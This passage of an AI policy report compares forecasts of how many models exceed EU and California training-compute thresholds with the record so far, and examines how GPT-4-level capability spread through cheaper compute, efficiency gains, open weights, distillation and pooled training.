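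Both groups tested their methods on past data. For 2020 through 2023, every actual count fell within Kumar and Manning's 90% interval. This supports their method less than a test on new data would, because they had used data from the same years to choose the growth rate, the range of shares and the division of compute. Some of the intervals are also very wide. For 2023, the interval for the number of models within a factor of ten of the largest was 5 to 35.

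In a stricter test, Epoch AI used only data up to 2022 to predict the number of new models in 2024, and its average error across four thresholds was 5 models. With data up to 2019, the average error was 8.5. But in these tests Epoch AI extended the overall trend in training compute instead of calculating compute growth from investment and hardware prices, so the tests don't check that calculation.

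### Counting only notable models

Both forecasts use Epoch AI's database of notable models. A model qualifies if it was state of the art, had over a million monthly users, cost over $1 million to train, received over 1,000 citations or had historical importance. This leaves out many smaller models. In spring 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 of them were notable, and 84 of those had compute estimates. The true number of models trained with 100 to 1,000 times less compute than the frontier could therefore be four or more times the forecast.

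The effect should be small for 10^26 FLOP in 2026, because models of that size will be close to the largest trained. They will also cost well over $1 million, so they automatically count as notable if Epoch AI hears of them. The problem arises in later years, because both methods extrapolate from a period when models far below the frontier were cheap and could easily be left out of the database. By 2028, 10^25 FLOP may be 1,000 times below the frontier, but models of that size will still cost millions of dollars.

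Kumar and Manning tried to correct for this by assigning more compute to smaller models. Their strongest correction raises the median forecast for 2028 from 165 to 359 models above 10^25 FLOP, but only from 81 to 113 models above 10^26. The forecast for the EU's threshold is therefore more likely to be too low than the one for California's.

### The forecasts against the record so far

Kumar and Manning forecast that 23 models would cross the 10^25 FLOP threshold by the end of 2024, and Epoch AI found 24. The forecast's median for the end of 2025 was 45. By the middle of that year, Epoch AI had listed 33, about halfway between the two year-end forecasts.

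The known count of models above 10^26 FLOP is much lower than either group expected. In a table from August 2026, Epoch AI gives 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 3, 3.8 × 10^26 for GPT-4.5 and 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4. Its older list also included a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4. That makes four models by the end of 2025, which is within Kumar and Manning's interval but below both medians. Only one later model has a public estimate above the threshold, which comes from the forum analyst. It brings the total to five, compared with forecasts of 24 and 30 for the end of 2026.

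Much of this gap is probably due to missing data. The August table has no estimate for at least 15 flagship models that Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI released between August 2025 and June 2026. If all of them exceeded 10^26 FLOP, the total would be about 20, within the range of both forecasts.

That would be too generous, though. Some of these models are probably updates built on the same pretraining run, and Epoch AI's forecast counts all models from one run as a single model. Others may be under the threshold, like GPT-5, which used an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. A true total of around ten seems plausible, which would match Epoch AI's conservative scenario and fall just below Kumar and Manning's interval.

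The size of the largest run is easier to check. The simplified forecast puts it at 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025 and 1.5 × 10^27 in 2026. Grok 4 exceeded the 2025 figure, and the analyst's estimate of 1.3 × 10^27 is close to the 2026 figure. But if Grok 4 is still the largest run, it is a third of the size forecast for 2026.

For the moving threshold, Kumar and Manning predicted 14 new models in 2025, with an interval of 7 to 25. Epoch AI's median input implies about 7. Six models released that year are estimated to have used at least 5 × 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of Grok 4's compute: Grok 3, Grok 4, GPT-4.5, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Grok 4 used about a third of their combined compute, so the largest model share for 2025 was at most 33% if these estimates are right. Google's models have no estimates, and adding them would lower the share and raise the count.

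Investment has grown faster than the model count. In Epoch AI's conservative scenario, spending on the largest cluster levels off at $30 billion by 2030, but Colossus 2 had already cost $35.8 billion by June 2026. That figure includes buildings and power equipment, and no known training run has used the whole site, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, a shortage of large clusters can't explain a low model count. A better explanation is that developers have put more of their compute into experiments, post-training and serving users, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. Both groups of forecasters assumed that the largest training runs would keep growing, and neither allowed for a leading developer choosing a smaller one.

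### Thresholds tied to the largest run

Kumar and Manning discuss a moving threshold as a possible rule for regulators. Every three months, the regulator would look up the largest existing training run. Any model trained in the next three months with at least a tenth of that run's compute would be subject to extra reporting duties. In their median forecast, a cut-off at about a third of the largest run would cover 6 to 8 new models a year, and one at about a thirtieth would cover 20 to 24.

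Tying thresholds to the largest training runs is attractive because it makes regulators' workload predictable. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) also suggests that this approach may keep the number of regulated models manageable. Epoch AI concludes that regulators using a fixed threshold would need either more staff or regular updates to the threshold.

But the workload is stable only if the largest model share stays stable. If the share fell to 5%, a regulator that had planned for 14 models a year would get 46. The regulator would also need a reliable figure for the largest run. Since mid-2025, Epoch AI has cut its estimate of Grok 3's training compute by about a quarter and raised its estimate for GPT-4.5 about sixfold. A legal duty to disclose training compute would help, but a developer in another country might not be subject to it.

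A more serious objection is that one company's training run could exempt its competitors from regulation. If a developer trained a model ten times larger than Grok 4, a competitor planning a model the size of Grok 3 would no longer be covered. In the simplified forecast for 2028, the threshold reaches 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP, so a model with three times Grok 4's training compute would be exempt. Training methods would also have improved by then, by 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year according to estimates cited by Epoch AI.

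Kumar and Manning acknowledge that the choice depends on whether risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from being ahead of other models. A moving threshold is useful for choosing which models to study most closely, since new capabilities usually appear in those models first, but it is a poor way to decide when a model is safe enough to ignore. Regulators could also use thresholds that don't involve compute. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* mentions a developer's number of employees and a model's number of commercial users, though neither would identify a dangerous model before its release.

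### From models to developers

Neither group forecast the number of developers, and Epoch AI named this as a priority for future work. The best available guide is Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP, which has 33 models from 12 developers, an average of 2.75 each. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had 19 of the models, or 6.3 each, while the other nine developers averaged 1.6.

The ratio also rises as a threshold gets older, because established developers keep releasing models. At the end of 2023, three developers had at most four models above 10^25 FLOP, or 1.3 each. The ratio had doubled a year and a half later. The next table therefore uses both 2.75 and 6.3 models per developer:

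| Forecast | Models | Developers, at 2.75 models each | Developers, at 6.3 models each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning, above 10^26, end of 2026 | 24 (12–38) | 9 (4–14) | 4 (2–6) |
| Epoch AI, above 10^26, start of 2027 | 30 (10–80) | 11 (4–29) | 5 (2–13) |
| Kumar and Manning, above 10^26, end of 2028 | 81 (45–148) | 29 (16–54) | 13 (7–23) |
| Kumar and Manning, above 10^25, end of 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 60 (37–111) | 26 (16–48) |
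| Epoch AI, above 10^26, by 2030 | 235 (61–528) | 85 (22–192) | 37 (10–83) |

The higher ratio fits the present better. About five developers have probably crossed 10^26 FLOP, which is close to the 4 and 5 in the last column. The match may be partly luck, since the number of models also looks lower than forecast. But the companies that can afford the largest runs tend to release models most often.

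The higher ratio also gives more believable numbers for 2028. At least 15 developers have reached 10^25 FLOP so far, including Alibaba if Epoch AI's speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^25 for Qwen3-Max is right. If 13 developers pass 10^26, most of these companies will have increased their training runs tenfold or less. For 29 to pass it, they would have to include at least 14 companies not yet known to have reached 10^25.

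The conversion has other weaknesses. A fixed ratio can't suit every scenario, because if compute spreads widely, many developers would have only one large model. The totals also include companies that have since stopped training large models, such as Inflection, and developers that sell only in markets without such rules.

The six known models at the moving frontier in 2025 came from three developers, two from each. At that ratio, the 14 to 16 new models a year that Kumar and Manning forecast would come from seven or eight developers. Epoch AI's three scenarios for 2030 would put one or two, five or six, or 28 developers near the largest run.

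## GPT-4-level training: how it came within reach of more developers

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, no other developer was known to have trained a model with as much compute. By late 2026 about nine developers had done so, and at least twelve had a model as capable as GPT-4. Repeating GPT-4's training run would cost around $40 million at October 2026 rental prices, but training an equally capable model could cost about $2 million.

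### GPT-4's compute, from one developer to nine

GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The estimates already given for the EU and Chinese counts, together with release dates from Epoch AI, show when others reached that amount:

| By | Developers | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 1 | OpenAI |
| December 2023 | 2 | Google |
| August 2024 | at least 6 | Anthropic, Meta, Mistral, xAI |
| Mid-2025 | 8 | ByteDance, Z.ai |
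| Late 2026 | at least 9 | Moonshot |

Three of the nine developers are doubtful, and excluding them leaves six. Mistral is exactly at GPT-4's level, the estimate for Z.ai looks too high for its budget, and the estimate for Moonshot depends on an assumed number of tokens.

Hardware for GPT-4-scale training runs has grown much faster than the number of developers. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could do 23 such runs a month, or around 70 in the 90 to 100 days that the original took. The calculation uses 16-bit performance to match GPT-4's training. At 40% utilization, the site's 370,000 H100 equivalents could do about 18 runs a month, so Lee's figure may be slightly high.

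Lee expected Colossus 2 to more than double Atlanta's number by the end of 2026, and it has exceeded that forecast. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated the site's capacity at 1.5 million H100e, enough for about 73 GPT-4-size runs a month at 40% utilization. GPT-4's training run used about 1% of Nvidia's available chips in 2022. But Colossus 2 has only a handful of users, all of which already have plenty of compute, so its growth does little to help developers that have never trained a model of this size.

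### What a GPT-4-size run costs in 2026

At 40% utilization, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP an hour. GPT-4's total therefore takes 14.7 million chip-hours, or 6,800 H100s for 90 days. The bill depends on how the developer rents them:

| Rental basis | Price per H100-hour | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| One-year contract, October 2025 | $1.70 | $25 million |
| One-year contract, March 2026 | $2.35 | $35 million |
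| Transactions, mid-October 2026 | $2.74 | $40 million |
| Median advertised price, mid-October 2026 | $3.53 | $52 million |
| Amazon's prepaid blocks, October 2026 | $5.97 | $88 million |

The contract prices come from SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, the two mid-October prices from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), and Amazon's price from IntuitionLabs, a consultancy. A team that achieves only 20% utilization would pay twice as much, and one that trains in 8-bit precision might pay half.

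GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train, and the same run now costs perhaps 40% as much. AI chips' performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, which would have cut the cost to about $25 million, but the chip shortage in 2026 pushed the price of renting them back up.

A newcomer with $40 million in early 2026 could still easily have failed to find 6,800 H100s in one place. SemiAnalysis reported that on-demand capacity had sold out for all types of GPU, and that customers who had some were refusing to give it up. The $40 million also covers only the final training run, and OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 cost about ten times as much as its final runs.

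### GPT-4's capability for less compute

Few developers have reason to repeat GPT-4's training run, because better methods now produce the same capability with much less compute. Researchers call this an improvement in algorithmic efficiency, though better training data accounts for part of it.

The best-known estimate is in Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which analysed 231 models from 2012 to 2023. The compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a reduction of nearly threefold a year. Applied to GPT-4, it gives:

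compute needed after t months = 2.1 × 10^25 ÷ 2^(t/8)

| Date | Halving every 14 months | Every 8 months | Every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 7.4 × 10^24 | 4.0 × 10^24 |
| March 2025 | 6.4 × 10^24 | 2.6 × 10^24 | 7.5 × 10^23 |
| March 2026 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 9.3 × 10^23 | 1.4 × 10^23 |

Real models offer a check. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many tests into one score, and the original GPT-4 scores 126. These later models scored about the same or higher:

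| Model | Released | ECI | Training compute (FLOP) | Predicted for GPT-4's level at that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 124 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 6.2 × 10^24 |
| Qwen2-72B | June 2024 | 126 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 5.7 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | July 2024 | 126 | 7.9 × 10^24 | 5.3 × 10^24 |
| Phi-4 | December 2024 | 131 | 9.3 × 10^23 | 3.4 × 10^24 |
| Gemma 3 27B | March 2025 | 131 | 2.3 × 10^24 | 2.6 × 10^24 |

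Four of the five models needed less compute than the formula predicts. Microsoft's Phi-4 reached the level predicted for March 2026 fifteen months early. The efficiency gains estimated from these models range from 2-fold to 14-fold a year, but a list of successful models is bound to be biased towards fast progress. GPT-4's score is also uncertain, with an interval of 121 to 134, and the June 2023 version scores only 122.

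A training run the size of Phi-4's would take about 300 H100s for 90 days and cost $1.8 million at the October transaction price. Universities and mid-sized companies could afford that. In Epoch AI's data, twelve organisations have models that score at least as high as GPT-4: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, MiniMax, Mistral, Moonshot, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai. The true number is probably higher, because the data lists models from Amazon and Cohere without scores.

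### How fast efficiency really improves

More recent estimates are mostly higher than threefold, and even less certain. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single capability scale using 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures the benefit of more compute, and b measures the quality of the methods. The estimate of k, 0.168, is an average across families of Llama models, each of which Meta trained with the same recipe at different sizes. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. Estimates of this factor range from 1 to 50, mainly because k differs between families. The value of k from Llama 2 implies a 4-fold reduction each year, and the value from Llama 3.1 implies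 a 20-fold reduction.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a personal best guess of 10-fold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about 3-fold from the falling price of using open models, after removing the part due to cheaper hardware. Raw prices for a fixed capability have fallen 9- to 900-fold a year. These falls are weak evidence about the cost of training because, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explains, they also reflect hardware, pricing and developers spending more on training to make models cheaper to run.

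The spread of GPT-4's capability depends on how fast followers can reach a level that someone else has already reached. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates this rate separately. The median of its trend lines is 16-fold algorithmic progress a year, and its author expects about 20-fold over the next year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. A commenter on the full post considers this an overestimate but thinks threefold is too low.

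The compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability can't keep falling at the high rates indefinitely. If it had fallen 10-fold a year, matching GPT-4 would have taken only 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP by March 2026, which seven H100s could perform in 90 days. Nobody seems to have trained a model that capable with close to that little compute.

One likely reason is that many improvements work best at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared modern language models with an older type of network and found that the newer design's advantage grew from 6-fold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. It attributes 88% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to changes whose benefit depends on scale. If that is right, small developers gain much less from better methods than one would expect from the headline rates. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and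 the result for 10^23 FLOP is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. The paper also leaves out better data, which is probably how Phi-4 did so well.

Even the slower rates complicate regulation based on compute thresholds. *The Closing Window* (2026), which cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year, points out that a threshold meant to catch dangerous models would have to keep falling. Eventually, a developer could train such a model on a cluster too small for anyone to monitor.

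### The access effect and the performance effect

Wider access to GPT-4's capability doesn't mean that the leaders have lost their advantage. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain this with a simple model:

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

The function f_h converts dollars into operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Both improve over time, so a given level of performance costs less each year (the access effect) and a given budget buys more performance (the performance effect). Both effects benefit everyone, including the leading companies.

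Suppose a leader spends 100 times as much as a follower. If algorithms improve 2.8-fold a year and chips 1.49-fold, a dollar goes 4.2 times as far each year. The follower, spending the same amount every year, reaches the leader's old level after:

ln(100) ÷ ln(4.2) = 3.2 years

By the time the follower matches the leader's old model, the leader still has 100 times the follower's compute if its budget has stayed constant. But Epoch AI finds that the cost of frontier training runs has been growing 3.5-fold a year. If the leader's spending grew at that rate, it would have about 5,500 times the follower's compute.

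The access effect matters more when people care about a fixed level of capability. If a model can help someone build a weapon, better models help only if defenders can use them to stop it. The access effect also matters more when performance reaches a ceiling. Classifiers have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a leader gains almost nothing from further spending and others catch up. The performance effect matters more when the rewards go to whoever is ahead, as in financial trading, or when new capabilities keep appearing at larger scales. In those cases, twelve developers with GPT-4's capability pose little threat to the company with the best model of 2026.

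In the basic model, everyone gets the same efficiency improvements, which Pilz and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. Secrecy favours the leaders, as do methods that work better at larger scale. OpenAI, for example, published GPT-2's architecture and training methods but almost nothing about GPT-4's. The basic model also assumes that actors can use only the AI models they train themselves, but Pilz and colleagues note that a leader can remove the investment barrier by releasing a model's weights.

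A more serious problem is that followers have caught up much faster than the model implies. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, used about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, or an eleventh of the estimate for GPT-5. It scored 148 on the ECI, less than six months after GPT-5 scored 150. Algorithms improving 2.8-fold a year would have taken more than two years to make up an elevenfold difference.

### How far open-weight models trail

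Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it without training anything. Llama 3.1 405B seems to have been the first open-weight model to score clearly above the original GPT-4, with 129 in July 2024, 16 months later. The delay has since become much shorter:

| Measure | Period | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general capability | October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general capability | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
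| AISI, cyber tasks | 2026 | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 |
| Epoch AI, cyber tasks | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the change from three months to four as a slight widening. Figures from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported in The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, suggest that the cyber gap has narrowed. AISI and Epoch AI use different tests, so their results don't form a single trend.

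Open models may lag the frontier by more than four months. The average gap in 2026 was 8 ECI points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take about seven months. *How far behind are open models* also compared public benchmarks with private ones, which are harder for developers to prepare for, and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference could come from testers running open models through hosting companies that serve them poorly.

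AISI treats the lag as time for security defenders to prepare by using the best closed models before similar abilities become available without safeguards, though even eight months isn't long to prepare.

The lag is a poor guide to how many actors can train a model. A company that downloads Kimi K2.5 gets the model's capabilities but not the chips, data or engineers that produced it. If Moonshot and the other open-weight developers stopped releasing weights, most of their users would have no way to make the next model themselves.

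### How much followers learn from leaders

Distillation (training on another model's outputs) can save much of the compute needed for training. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of BERT's performance with 3% of the training compute. Training on synthetic data works similarly, as in Microsoft's Phi models.

Nobody has measured how much of the open-weight lag depends on distillation, but Kimi K2.5 allows a rough upper limit. If methods improve 10-fold a year, ordinary progress explains about a threefold saving in the time between GPT-5 and K2.5. Distillation might explain the remaining factor of four, but so might better data than OpenAI's or an error in the speculative estimate for GPT-5. If distillation explained all of it, losing access to leaders' outputs would delay a developer like Moonshot by about seven months. If methods improve only 3-fold a year, the unexplained factor is nearly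 seven, and the delay would be about 21 months.

The real effect is probably smaller. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their analysis and still found roughly 6-fold annual progress, so followers' gains don't all come from distillation. Stopping distillation would probably lengthen the lag by months and raise the cost of catching up, but it wouldn't limit GPT-4-level capability to a few companies again.

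### Pooling chips over the internet

Developers without a large cluster could also combine many small ones over the internet. Chips normally exchange updates after every batch, but internet connections are too slow for this. Pooled training reduces the traffic by having each site train separately for many steps and then share a compressed summary of its changes. Each site still needs enough memory to hold the model, or has to split the model with other sites over slow connections.

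The first well-known run of this kind at a substantial scale was INTELLECT-1, which the start-up Prime Intellect finished in November 2024. The model had 10 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. The largest widely reported run since then is Covenant-72B, from early 2026, which trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. That comes to 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which a single cluster of about 160 H100s could perform in 90 days.

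Covenant-72B used about 1/44 of GPT-4's compute and about 1/1,000 of that used for Grok 4, the largest known run. The gap between pooled runs and the largest run hasn't shrunk since November 2024, when the record was Gemini Ultra's 5 × 10^25 FLOP, about 800 times what INTELLECT-1 used. Pooled runs have since grown roughly fivefold a year, the same as the long-run trend for frontier models.

Microsoft's phi-3-medium used slightly less compute than Covenant-72B and scored 121, within a point of GPT-4's June 2023 version, so a pooled run with equally good data might already match GPT-4. A run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 200 times as much compute as Covenant-72B, equivalent to 33,000 H100s for three months, which volunteers are unlikely to supply. A company or government with several medium-sized data centres could more plausibly carry out such a run, and inspectors looking only for single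 large sites could miss it.
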